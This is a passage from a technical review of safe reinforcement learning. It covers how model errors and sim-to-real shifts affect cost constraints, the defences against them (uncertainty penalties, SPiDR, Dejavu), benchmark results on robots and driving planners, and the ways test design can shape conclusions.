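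Return forecasts are open to the same kind of selection, but they only have to rank plans correctly, because the planner compares them with each other. A model that overstates every return by 10 leads to the same choice as a perfect one. The planner compares predicted costs with a fixed limit, so when that limit binds, the size of each prediction has to be right too, and a model that understates every cost by 10 can let unsafe plans through.

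### Where the physics changes

Some hazards are also hard to model because the dynamics change abruptly near them. On a bend with a radius of 10 meters and a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car can hold the curve up to about 8.9 meters per second, but slides at higher speeds. If the recorded drives never exceeded 8 meters per second, a model fitted to them will probably predict that the car also holds the curve at 9.5 meters per second. A planner using that model may then choose 9.5 if speed earns reward.

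Contact is similar. Suppose two states 1 centimeter apart, one touching a wall and one not, lead to speeds that differ by 1 meter per second. To fit both, a network's prediction has to change at a rate of 100 meters per second per meter. Younger's planner needs networks whose outputs change gradually, and according to the paper, this limit makes them less expressive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed contact forces from the observations of two simulated robots because these forces are difficult to model.

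However, not every hazard involves an abrupt change in the physics. Safety Gym's Car robot can drive through the circular hazards without any effect on its motion, and breaking a speed limit doesn't suddenly change how a running robot's legs move. Where the hazard is only a rule, the model may be inaccurate for lack of data, but not because of the physics. Abrupt changes can also occur where there is reward, as when a robot has to grasp an object or kick a ball.

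### The same average error in three places

Suppose Car drives ten laps of 100 steps each. On every lap, five steps take it past a hazard, which the planner aims to clear by 10 centimeters. Five other steps take it through a gate that extends 15 centimeters to either side of its center, and each passage earns 2.2 units of return. Car replans at every step, so errors don't accumulate. The table compares three models, each with an average error of 1 centimeter in predicted position. All three forecast a return of 22 and a cost of 0.

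| Where the model's error lies | Real return | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm at every step | 22 | 0 |
| 20 cm towards the hazard at the five steps beside it, none elsewhere | 22 | 50 |
| 20 cm sideways at the five steps through the gate, none elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

When the model's error is beside the hazard, Car ends up 10 centimeters inside it and incurs twice its cost budget of 25, though its return matches the forecast. Car loses its whole return but harms nothing if the error is at the gate instead. The example shows that average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, but errors raise cost rather than reduce return only if they do cluster around hazards.

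Ordinary testing could easily miss the dangerous model. On recorded drives that stay far from the hazard, it would make no errors and would score better than the model that is 1 centimeter off everywhere.

### Charging for uncertainty

CAP, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, raises the predicted cost wherever the model may be wrong. Its agent plans with the cost

c(s, a) + γβ × u(s, a),

where c is the ordinary cost of action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, β limits how large the expected future cost can be, and u is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action. The paper proves that any policy that meets the budget with this inflated cost in the model also meets it with the ordinary cost in reality.

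The difficulty is finding u. For small worlds with S states and A actions, the paper uses

u = √(S / (8n) × ln(4SA / δ)),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. In the paper's 8-by-8 grids, with four actions and δ at 0.05, this comes to about 8.9/√n. The error can't exceed 1, so the formula is uninformative until the agent has tried an action about 80 times in the same cell. Agents in the experiment collected 500 samples in each of 30 rounds, or about 59 for each combination of cell and action.

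Ma and colleagues accordingly replace the formula with κ/√n in the grids, and with a measure based on an ensemble of neural networks in larger tasks. After every episode, they adjust κ by

κ ← κ + α × (real cost − limit),

never letting it fall below zero. This resembles a Lagrange multiplier, but a multiplier raises the price of all cost, whereas κ raises the forecast only where the model is uncertain. The rule needs measurements of real cost, so it can't protect an agent on its first run in a new environment.

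The next table compares the effects of different values of κ. In HalfCheetah, agents trained for 100 episodes with a cost limit of 152. In Car-Racing, they trained for 200 episodes with a cost limit of 0. Car-Racing uses image observations and adds a cost of 1 for every step on which a wheel skids.

| Task and penalty | Return | Cost | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80 |
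| HalfCheetah, κ = 0.1 | 1,774 | 179.9 | 70 |
| HalfCheetah, κ = 1 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah, κ = 10 | −37 | 5.4 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah, adaptive κ | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
| Car-Racing, none | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| Car-Racing, κ = 0.1 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| Car-Racing, κ = 1 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| Car-Racing, κ = 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Car-Racing, adaptive κ | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

Compared with no penalty, the adaptive penalty cut HalfCheetah's cost by 27 percent and its return by 8 percent. In Car-Racing, it cut cost by 96 percent and return by 19 percent. These results fit the idea that planners underestimate cost when nothing corrects for model error. In both tasks, though, return was higher with the smallest penalty than with none. If that isn't chance, planners were also losing reward by relying on their models where the models were wrong.

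HalfCheetah is also a poor test of whether errors gather near hazards, because its cost is its speed and its reward is mostly speed too. The grids are a better test. Their rewards and costs come at random from the same distribution, and a move has the same 20 percent chance of slipping in every cell, so the physics doesn't make costly cells harder to predict. Yet without a penalty, agents chose a policy that broke the limit in about 10 of the 30 rounds. With the adaptive penalty, they never did in 100 grids, and their return was only about 1 percent lower. Evidently, when a policy sits right at its limit, scattered errors are enough to cause violations, even if the model is no less accurate near the harm.

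### Ten steps ahead

Thomas and colleagues rely on short forecasts instead. Their method, SMBPO, treats a state as unsafe if it is a safety violation or if every sequence of actions from it leads to one within H steps. In the model, a violation traps the agent in a state where it receives a reward of −C forever. For an agent with perfect predictions in a deterministic world, unsafe actions are never worth taking if

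C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 if disaster follows within 10 steps but about 1.73 if it can take 100, because the agent can collect more reward first and discounts the penalty more.

For an imperfect model, the paper's guarantee requires the model to predict a set of possible next states that always contains the true one, and the agent to plan for the worst state in that set. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a model that is confidently wrong near hazards, which is the problem at issue, because its set would leave out the true state there. In the tested version, Thomas and colleagues instead averaged over their models' predictions, because planning for the worst seemed to discourage exploration. On simulated robots that had to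 run without falling, or without hitting their heads, SMBPO still matched or beat the returns of methods without a model, with a fraction of their violations. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed the growth in reward.

Longer forecasts reveal dangers sooner but are less accurate, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation* reports that extending forecasts to five steps made safety much worse, mainly for the Point and Car robots. This didn't happen for running robots with speed limits, which the paper attributes to more accurate models of those robots.

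### Counting errors where the policy goes

The bound on real cost that As and colleagues derived for SPiDR makes the location of errors explicit. In full, their lemma is

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average of D(s, a).

D(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, or how far, on average, probability would have to move to turn the first distribution into the second. The average is taken over the randomized simulators and the states and actions the policy reaches in them, weighted by how often it reaches them. L is again how steeply expected future cost changes between neighboring states.

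If Car spends 5 percent of its steps beside the hazard, where the model's errors are 20 centimeters, the average of D is 0.01 meters. With L at 2 per meter and γ at 0.9, real cost can exceed simulated cost by at most 0.18. That limit rises to 1.8 for a policy that spends half its steps beside the hazard and falls to zero for one that never goes there in simulation, however bad the model is at that spot. This supports the objection that errors in places the agent never visits do no harm, but a constrained agent with no slack often earns its extra reward by going close to hazards.

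The lemma is weakest at sharp boundaries. If moving 1 centimeter across the edge of a hazard raises expected future cost by 1, L is at least 100 per meter, and the allowance in the first case grows from 0.18 to 9. Because L is a single number for the whole environment, the steepest edge loosens the bound everywhere.

SPiDR's penalty replaces the unknown D with disagreement among simulators. For each state and action, SPiDR adds up the variances of the simulators' predictions for every component of the next state, multiplies the sum by a weight λ, and adds the result to the cost. If three simulators put Car's sideways position at 0, 10 and 20 centimeters, the variance is about 0.0067 square meters, and a λ of 50 adds 0.33 to that step's cost.

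The paper also proves that this disagreement can replace D, up to a constant factor and a remainder, if the real system is close to the mixture of simulators. It may not be close if all the simulators leave out the same effect.

### Disagreement is not error

In one run of a four-legged robot plotted by As and colleagues, disagreement between simulators spikes at several moments, including 4.6 and 5.3 on the time axis, and these coincide with the robot stumbling or flipping. This is probably the most vivid evidence that predictions are worst near unsafe states. But it is a single run, and the disagreement is between simulators rather than between a simulator and a real robot.

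The same paper maps how much simulators disagree about a cart that has to swing up a pole. Disagreement grows with the force of the action and, whenever the force isn't zero, is highest when the pole is nearly upright, where small differences decide which way it falls. As and colleagues see this as a reason to penalize uncertainty for the sake of safety. But the task requires the pole to be upright, so in this case the simulators disagree most at the goal.

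A learned model can also be wrong when an ensemble of predictors shows little disagreement. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) used 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car to train a world model, which predicts a compressed summary of what a robot observes. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement within the ensemble stayed low everywhere, including in the slippery zone, and safety filters from earlier work let the car collide.

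Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the car observes one step later. When recent errors grow, the filter widens the range of possible next states and rates each action by the least safe of them. The measured error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, early enough for the filter to steer the car away from the obstacle. The experiment directly measured model error under a shift, but Cao and Bansal chose where to put the slippery zone, so it doesn't show where errors arise naturally.

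In six simulated tasks, As and colleagues found that policies trained with ordinary domain randomization had a higher safety cost in the test environment than in training. Training therefore underestimated this cost, but the result doesn't show which states were responsible. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that selection by a planner can amplify model errors, but that this doesn't show the model caused every later failure. A planner with perfect predictions can still hit a hazard that its designers left out of the cost function.

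Researchers mostly assume the middle step, that prediction errors are larger near hazards than elsewhere. They could test it by grouping one-step errors by distance to the nearest hazard and, separately, by distance to the nearest goal, comparing only places with similar amounts of data. Younger's setup already provides much of what this test needs, because every observation includes the distance to the nearest violation.

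### Accidents as training data

If a lack of unsafe data causes the problem, the remedy is to add some. Simulated agents can crash as often as needed to produce it. SMBPO first collects data with a random policy, and Younger assumes a dataset that contains violations. *SAFER* (2026) trains a driving world model on staged, expert-annotated failures, so the model covers much of what the planner will later explore.

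In Latyshev and colleagues' method, SPOWL, the agent collects its own unsafe data. Early in training, it underestimated short-range costs because it had far more safe experience than unsafe experience. After 5 million steps on a task where the Point robot drives to goals among hazards, it had a return of 26.9 and a cost of 1.5. TD-MPC2, the method SPOWL builds on, has no safety constraint and had a return of 27.5 and a cost of 52.3. On a harder version with more obstacles, SPOWL's return was half of TD-MPC2's (13.7 against 27.4), but its cost was 4.8 instead of 179.

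In SPOWL's tests, cost forecasts were also too low because of how the agent chose among its estimates, rather than because of its data. Agents often keep several estimates of future reward and use the lowest to guard against optimism. When Latyshev and colleagues applied the same rule to cost, the forecasts became too optimistic, and the underestimates led to dangerous violations. Using the highest estimate made the agent too cautious, so they used the average.

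An imperfect model can still reduce total harm. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) derive one error bound that applies equally to return and cost, and stop each imagined trajectory once the accumulated disagreement among their models becomes too large. Their agent kept to its limits slightly less consistently than agents without a model, but it learned from far fewer real steps. As a result, on a task where a four-legged robot runs between walls it could knock over, their agent incurred a total cost of about 18,000 before it found a good policy within the limit, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for the other constrained agents.

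Data from unsafe states fill the gap only for the physical conditions under which they were collected. Cao and Bansal's training data included collisions, but their world model still failed in the slippery zone because the car moved faster there than it ever had in the data.

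## Measurements of reward and cost together, in simulators and on robots

Early experiments that measured both skill and safety used toy grids. Later ones used simulated walkers, a race car and a four-legged robot.

### Solved, stuck or in the lava

Kenton and colleagues used 5-by-5 lava grids. An agent scored +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching lava, and 0 if it did neither within 50 steps. The agents learned with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Some agents performed perfectly on their training grids but touched lava on new ones. Ordinary DQN agents still did this after training on 1,000 grids.

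In a harder version, the agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it and had to move to reveal the rest of the map. Agents solved fewer new grids than when they could see everything, but about the same share of episodes ended in lava, so most of the extra failures must have been harmless. Agents were less competent but about as safe in the harder version, although this compares two versions of a task rather than one agent before and after a shift.

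A safety device such as the over-cautious blocker can produce the same result. When the blocker rejects an agent's preferred action, the agent tries its next-best one, and if the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends. Such an episode counts as neither solved nor catastrophic, so every false alarm risks turning a grid the agent would have solved into a safe failure.

The same researchers also used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every hazard except lava and trained agents on 10 to 200 levels. Having nine agents vote on each action had reduced catastrophes in the grids, but a vote among five made little difference in CoinRun. The fatal move in the grids comes one step before the lava, while in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in the air. Disagreement among the five agents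 helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, at least for agents trained on few levels, but it helped less ten steps ahead.

CoinRun's results are hard to interpret because the agent had little reason to learn the preference it was supposed to carry over from training. It earned 5 for the coin and lost 5 for either falling into lava or running out of time. Apart from the delay, it had no reason in training to prefer a harmless timeout to a fatal jump, but the evaluation treated a timeout as acceptable and lava as a catastrophe.

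In both environments, the test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, so the agents' problem was too few training examples, not changed physics. Neither environment had a separate cost or a budget.

### Longer legs and heavier bodies

Mankowitz and colleagues trained constrained policies on ten tasks, with a cost separate from the reward. Each policy learned its task and met its cost limit on average. They then changed one physical property at a time without retraining. In their plotted examples, which include a cart with a pole, a walker and a quadruped, return fell and constraint violations grew as the change got larger.

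Skill and safety seem to fail together here, but the measure of harm makes it hard to tell which got worse first. The researchers report overshoot, which is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. A policy whose cost starts below the limit can therefore become much more harmful before its overshoot rises above zero, while any loss of return shows up immediately.

They then compared training methods on six tasks, in altered environments that no agent had trained on. The next table averages the results for two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The highest possible return is 1,000, and cost is an average per step.

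| What training prepares for | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the normal environment | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| The worst case for return | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| The worst case for cost | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both worst cases | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

In the tasks the paper describes in detail, the limit was 0.1 or 0.115, so an overshoot of 0.18 means the cost was well over twice the limit. Preparing for the worst return raised average return by 5 percent with D4PG and 15 percent with DMPO but barely changed the overshoot. Preparing for the worst cost cut the overshoot by more than a third without lowering return.

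That is evidence against the idea that agents automatically become safer as their skill becomes more robust. If the same weakness caused both failures, making the agents better at the task in altered environments should have made them safer too. However, the differences in return are about as large as the spread between training runs, so the finding that overshoot stayed flat is more reliable than the finding that return improved. The table also has no returns from the unaltered environment, so it doesn't show how much the shifts reduced task performance.

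### Why 51 percent proves little

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used five control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged robot and with a four-legged one. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the safety budget allowed 100 unsafe steps. They trained five policies for each combination of task and method, then changed the pole's length, the two-legged robot's torso length or the four-legged robot's torso density.

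RAMU collects data in a single environment and models how that environment might have differed. For each recorded step, it generates five versions in which every component of the movement is up to 20 percent larger or smaller. It estimates the future cost of each version and gives more weight to the higher estimates. With the paper's settings, the five weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the estimated costs are 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10, the agent trains on a cost of 15.9 instead of the unweighted average of 14. RAMU does the same for return, with the largest weight on the lowest estimate.

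| Training method | Tests within the limit | Return, relative to standard | Cost, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, plain average of the five versions | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, same property as the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
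| An adversary that sometimes takes over the controls | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The first figure is close to what we would expect if every policy finished training with zero slack, exactly at its cost budget, and cost rose steadily with torso length. The test lengths extend equally far above and below the training length, so about half of the tests would push the policy over budget and the other half would leave it within budget.

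But many other explanations fit 51 percent equally well. The figure averages five tasks, so it could come from two tasks with a pass rate of 100 percent, two with 0 percent and one with 55 percent. Cost might also rise whichever way the torso changes, because the policy learned to walk with one particular body. Zero slack would then predict a pass rate near zero, and 51 percent would mean that many policies had slack. Telling these explanations apart would require each policy's cost in training and its cost at torso values above and below the one used in training.

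The table also can't show whether return fell in the test environments. It reports each method's return divided by the return of standard training in the same environment, so standard training always scores 1.00, even if a longer torso halves its return from 900 to 450. Queeney and Benosman's appendix plots return and cost in each test environment without this adjustment, so a decline in skill would appear in those curves.

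The table is more useful for comparing defenses. Domain randomization raised the pass rate from 51 to 76 percent when it varied the property that later changed, but only to 55 percent when it varied a different one, such as friction when torso density later changed.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

Researchers choose the distribution shift in simulated tests, but on real robots it comes from the simulator's errors. In hardware trials by As and colleagues, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded the safety limit on both a race car and a Unitree Go1, while policies trained with their own method, SPiDR, stayed within it.

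The two costs help explain why the machines failed differently. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and it incurred a cost of 1 at every step on which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. A robot can follow commands well while bending its legs too far, so this cost can rise without hurting the task. The ordinary policy roughly fit this pattern, since its cost rose while its reward fell about as much as SPiDR's.

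The car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of each collision equaled the car's kinetic energy, so hitting an obstacle at twice the speed quadrupled the cost. Excess speed also made the ordinary policy overshoot its target. Driving too fast could therefore reduce both task performance and safety, and SPiDR improved both by driving more slowly.

As and colleagues also ran RAMU, the method that met its limit in 80 percent of the simulated tests, on the Go1. It followed the commands in only 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed all of its trials without a fall. Ten clean trials of a single policy would still be compatible with a fall rate of up to about 26 percent. They ran RAMU with its default settings and a single simulator, which they think is the main reason it failed, and suggest it might transfer better when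 combined with domain randomization. Still, RAMU's success under changes to one property of a simulated body was a poor guide to whether it could walk on a real robot.

Two simpler remedies failed as well:

- Lowering the car's training budget, first to 7.5 and then to zero, reduced its real cost but not enough to meet the limit. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the constraint at all.
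- Widening the range of throttle settings in training, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, didn't make ordinary domain randomization safe for a simulated car. The training simulator left out the forces between tires and ground, and a wider range of throttle settings doesn't put them back.

The failure of the lower budget suggests that leaving some slack is not enough to solve the problem. SPiDR adds caution where the simulators disagree, instead of adding the same amount everywhere as a lower budget does.

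SPiDR had one advantage in these trials, because the researchers tuned the weight on its penalty partly on the real robots. They started with a large weight and lowered it until the real cost came close to the budget. If the starting weight is large enough, the first run is already safe, so the tuning mainly recovers performance. Ordinary domain randomization has no such setting, and the comparison would be fairer if it had an equivalent.

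The result for ordinary training isn't specific to one learning algorithm. When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO, ordinary domain randomization again met the limit only in simulation. Ordinary domain randomization also exceeded the limit in all six of their simulated transfer tasks.

### Testing a policy before it acts

Another approach is to let the policy fail on paper. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (November 2026) presents a test called Dejavu for replacing a policy that already operates safely:

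1. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the current policy and, in the paper's example, penalizing it for straying far from that policy.
2. Record runs of the current policy in the real environment.
3. Use those recordings to estimate what the candidate would cost there.
4. Deploy the candidate if an upper bound on its average cost is below the limit. Otherwise, keep the current policy.

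The third step uses importance sampling. If the candidate is twice as likely as the current policy to take the recorded actions, the costs that follow count twice. The estimated cost of one recorded run is

sum over t of γᵗ × wₜ × cₜ,

where cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor and wₜ is the product of the two policies' probability ratios up to that step. These products can get out of hand. If the candidate is 1 percent more likely to take each action in a run of 100 steps, the final weight is 2.7. If it is 5 percent more likely, the final weight is about 131, and a few runs dominate the estimate. A candidate that differs a lot from the current policy therefore needs far more data to pass.

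Repeated testing creates another problem, since a test that errs 5 percent of the time will eventually let an unsafe policy through. Dejavu splits a fixed allowance for error among all future tests. In the simplest version, with an allowance of 7.5 percent, the first three tests may err with probabilities of 3.75, 1.25 and 0.625 percent, and later tests share the rest. With another 2.5 percent for the chance that the original policy was unsafe, the probability that any deployed policy ever exceeds the limit is at most 10 percent.

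This guarantee holds however bad the simulator is. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass it, so its errors slow progress but don't cause harm. The guarantee does assume that the real environment stays fixed, so it wouldn't cover a second shift after the test.

The experiments used three tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators and 20 training runs each. A simulated runner had to stay below 3.21 meters per second, a Point robot had to avoid 16 hazards, and an agent had to cross a frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. Dejavu stayed within the safety limit on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including HCPI and SPiDR. HCPI, an older testing method, was so cautious that its policies hardly improved. SPiDR used no data from the real environment. CPO, the constrained algorithm from earlier sections, earned the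 most reward but often exceeded the limit.

CPO's violations aren't evidence about distribution shift, because it trained directly in the environment where its policies ran, which was itself a simulation. The comparison also includes no ordinary simulator-trained policies deployed without the test, so it doesn't show how many violations the test prevented.

Dejavu checks only cost. A candidate that is safe but worse at its task can pass, so the test won't detect a shift that damages only skill. Reward rose anyway in these experiments, but an operator concerned about both kinds of failure would need a second test for return.

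### Ten results, four outcomes

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) reports return and cost before and after a shift for five methods on two tasks. The cost limit is 10 in PointGoal2, a Safety Gym navigation task for the Point robot, and 20 in a driving task where an automated car controls its speed behind a human driver. Han and Feng tested each method in 64 new simulated environments.

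| Task and training method | Return | Cost | Return kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2, one simulator | 93.0 → 91.4 | 9.70 → 29.62 | 98% |
| PointGoal2, domain randomization | 61.2 → 83.2 | 9.63 → 35.92 | 136% |
| PointGoal2, SPiDR | 35.5 → 43.4 | 9.95 → 11.20 | 123% |
| PointGoal2, adversarial sensor errors | 30.2 → 12.9 | 9.76 → 24.07 | 43% |
| PointGoal2, Han and Feng's method | 35.2 → 49.6 | 9.46 → 8.86 | 141% |
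| Driving, one simulator | 477.7 → 284.4 | 19.27 → 30.98 | 60% |
| Driving, domain randomization | 455.2 → 405.3 | 15.38 → 21.58 | 89% |
| Driving, SPiDR | 441.3 → 279.9 | 15.55 → 18.53 | 63% |
| Driving, adversarial sensor errors | 434.8 → 366.0 | 21.03 → 27.80 | 84% |
| Driving, Han and Feng's method | 434.1 → 364.9 | 14.00 → 16.80 | 84% |

The first row shows a very clear case of competent but unsafe behavior. The agent kept 98 percent of its return while its cost tripled. With domain randomization, return rose by a third and cost almost quadrupled, apparently because the new environments made both goals and hazards easier to reach.

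All five PointGoal2 agents finished training with almost no slack below the cost limit, so that task was an easy test of the threshold claim. The driving agents had more slack, with domain randomization and SPiDR both starting about 4.5 below the limit. After the shift, cost rose by 6.2 for domain randomization, which exceeded the limit, and by 3.0 for SPiDR, which stayed within it but lost 37 percent of its return. Slack alone therefore doesn't explain which agents remained safe. The driving returns had standard deviations of 160 to 276 between tests after the shift, so the losses of return in that task are rough estimates.

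Han and Feng write that the three methods without special protection against the gap kept high rewards but violated the limit. In their results, however, the agent trained with adversarial sensor errors lost more than half its return on PointGoal2. In the driving task, the same agent was already slightly over the limit in training.

The paper sets no minimum return for competence, so how many agents count as competent depends on the threshold chosen. The next table sorts the ten results by three possible standards.

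| Return an agent must keep | Competent, safe | Competent, unsafe | Incompetent, safe | Incompetent, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Under the loosest standard, six of the seven failures are competent but unsafe, as the frequency claim predicts. Under the strictest standard, three of nine are, and failures of both competence and safety are more common. Floor effects also matter here. After the shift, the PointGoal2 agent trained in one simulator still earned almost twice as much reward as the only agent that stayed within the cost limit.

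That safe agent used Han and Feng's method, which adapts during use. One network summarizes recent experience to infer what sort of environment the agent is in, and another predicts the whole range of future costs. The agent first judges its actions by the worse part of that range, then considers more of the range as it learns about the environment. When the researchers removed this initial caution on PointGoal2, cost started above the limit and fell as the agent gathered experience. Whether an agent satisfies its constraint in a given environment can therefore depend on when cost is measured. The other four methods had no chance to adapt, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven.

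### Who chooses the shift

The table below sorts these studies into the four outcomes, using the 75 percent standard for Han and Feng's results. It leaves out Queeney and Benosman because their summary doesn't show which of the safe policies could still do the task.

| Study | Competent, safe | Competent, unsafe | Incompetent, safe | Incompetent, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, new levels | Solved levels | Ruled out by design | Timeouts and blocked episodes | Episodes ending in lava |
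| Mankowitz and colleagues, altered bodies | Unaltered environment | Probably smaller changes | None reported | Probably larger changes |
| As and colleagues, Go1 | SPiDR | Domain randomization | None reported | RAMU, if a fall counts as harm |
| As and colleagues, race car | SPiDR | None reported | None reported | Domain randomization, which often missed its target |
| *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* | Dejavu and SPiDR | None from a shift | None reported | None reported |
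| Han and Feng, PointGoal2 | Their method | One simulator, domain randomization and, narrowly, SPiDR | None | Adversarial sensor errors |
| Han and Feng, driving | Their method | Domain randomization, adversarial sensor errors | SPiDR | One simulator |

The number of entries in each column doesn't show how often each outcome occurs. Apart from Kenton and colleagues, who mostly compared existing techniques, these researchers were proposing safety methods, and a new safety method needs a baseline that fails. A shift is little use for this if it leaves ordinary policies safe or destroys every policy's skill. The most convenient test raises cost but leaves the task possible, and that kind of test is also the most likely to produce competent but unsafe baselines.

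The test settings of As and colleagues show how this can happen without bad faith. In their version of PointGoal2, the test environments only reduced damping, by up to 40 percent, and only made the motors stronger. In one of the quadruped tasks, they only reduced friction. Less damping and stronger motors probably make a robot faster, which would tend to raise both its reward and its cost. A fair test of whether safety is more fragile than skill would also include the opposite changes, as the symmetric ranges of Queeney and Benosman do. The diabetes study, by contrast, tested on other patients from the same groups, and skill and safety got worse together.

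Researchers choose the constraints as well. Queeney and Benosman tried four levels of strictness for each task and picked the strictest level at which a constrained agent could match an unconstrained agent's return, or the level at which it came closest. This is a sensible way to make a benchmark both hard and solvable, but it also ensures that the baseline starts out skilled and probably leaves it close to the constraint's limit.

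The hardware trials are less subject to this kind of selection, because nobody designed the difference between the simulator and a real Go1. They are also the clearest cases of a policy that met its cost limit in training and then exceeded it on a real robot. But they cover only two robots, with costs and budgets that the researchers chose, and when the policies exceeded their limits, task performance held up on only one of the robots.

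## What driving shows about rare situations

Unlike the two robots in the hardware trials, self-driving cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles among people, in situations that no researcher picked. Most of those miles are routine. Harm is concentrated in the long tail, the many situations that are each too rare to appear often in training data, such as a flooded lane or a group of people walking down the middle of the road.

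Suppose a car drives 0.1 percent of its miles in unusual situations, where it crashes once per thousand miles, and the rest in ordinary traffic, where it crashes once per million miles. In a million miles, it would have about one crash of each kind, so about half its crashes would come from 0.1 percent of its miles. A million miles of training data with the same mix would contain only a thousand unusual miles. If these covered a hundred kinds of situation, the car would have an average of ten miles of practice with each.

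A car that handles a rare situation badly may keep going and hit something, or it may stop and never finish its trip. Simulated tests and the records of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, contain examples of both.

### Progress multiplied by penalties

A planner is the part of driving software that chooses a car's path and speed. Open-loop tests compare its plans with what a human driver did in a recording. Closed-loop tests let the planner drive, so its choices affect what happens next. *CriticalScenes* (2026) explains that a plan can look reasonable compared with a recording but turn out differently once the car acts on it and has to replan. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, points out that the recording fixes the car's progress in open-loop tests, so these tests can't reveal stalls.

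Closed-loop tests use several measures. Route completion is the share of the route that the car covers. The collision rate is the number of collisions per trip or per kilometer, while infractions include both collisions and broken traffic rules. The success rate, or arrival rate, is the share of trips in which the car reaches its destination without a safety violation. Stalls and crashes both count as failures, so this rate can't distinguish them. *CarPLAN* (2026) therefore reports progress, collisions and driving off the road alongside arrivals.

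Many benchmarks rank planners by a driving score, which is route completion multiplied by a penalty for infractions. Suppose each collision multiplies the score by 0.6. A planner that completes its route but hits a car scores 100 × 0.6 = 60. A planner that has no infractions but stops permanently after 60 percent of the route also scores 60. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a safety failure from a competence failure. *WorkIng* solves this problem by reporting both factors as well as their product.

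In scenes where stopping is the right thing to do, *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) changes the goal so that waiting in a safe place counts as completing the task. Without that change, a planner that correctly waited for a police officer's signal could look as if it had stalled.

### Roundabouts in 2020

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained planners on demonstrations from one town in the driving simulator CARLA, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns, none of which appeared in training (*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*). Two existing planners, Learning by Cheating and Deep Imitative Models, had succeeded on almost every trip in CARLA's standard test, which uses a second town. On roundabouts, Learning by Cheating succeeded on 8 percent of trips and Deep Imitative Models on 20 percent.

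Those failures weren't all stalls. On the unusual turns, Learning by Cheating never succeeded, yet it drove an average of 208 meters per trip. Deep Imitative Models averaged only 108 meters but succeeded 74 percent of the time, with a similar rate of infractions. Learning by Cheating evidently kept moving without reaching its destination, perhaps because it missed the turn.

Filos and colleagues also tested a more cautious planner. It trains several copies of a model that rates how closely a plan resembles an expert's driving, and picks the plan whose lowest rating is highest. It raised success from 74 to 87 percent on odd turns, from 70 to 88 percent on hills and from 20 to 42 percent on roundabouts, compared with Deep Imitative Models, which uses a single copy. Its infraction rates were 12, 73 and 30 percent lower, respectively, although these rates varied too much for the exact reductions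 to mean much. Caution improved both skill and safety, which fits the view that they share causes.

### Driving into a picture of a road

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs 100 ordinary routes in the CARLA driving simulator with 100 altered ones. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic and differ in only one thing, such as the type of obstacle. The table gives results for seven learned planners and for a rule-based expert that receives exact information from the simulator.

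| Planner | Driving score | Success rate | Score lost | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 24.7 → 24.5 | 39.1% → 31.4% | 0.8% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 47.5 → 44.0 | 36.3% → 27.6% | 7.4% | 24.0% |
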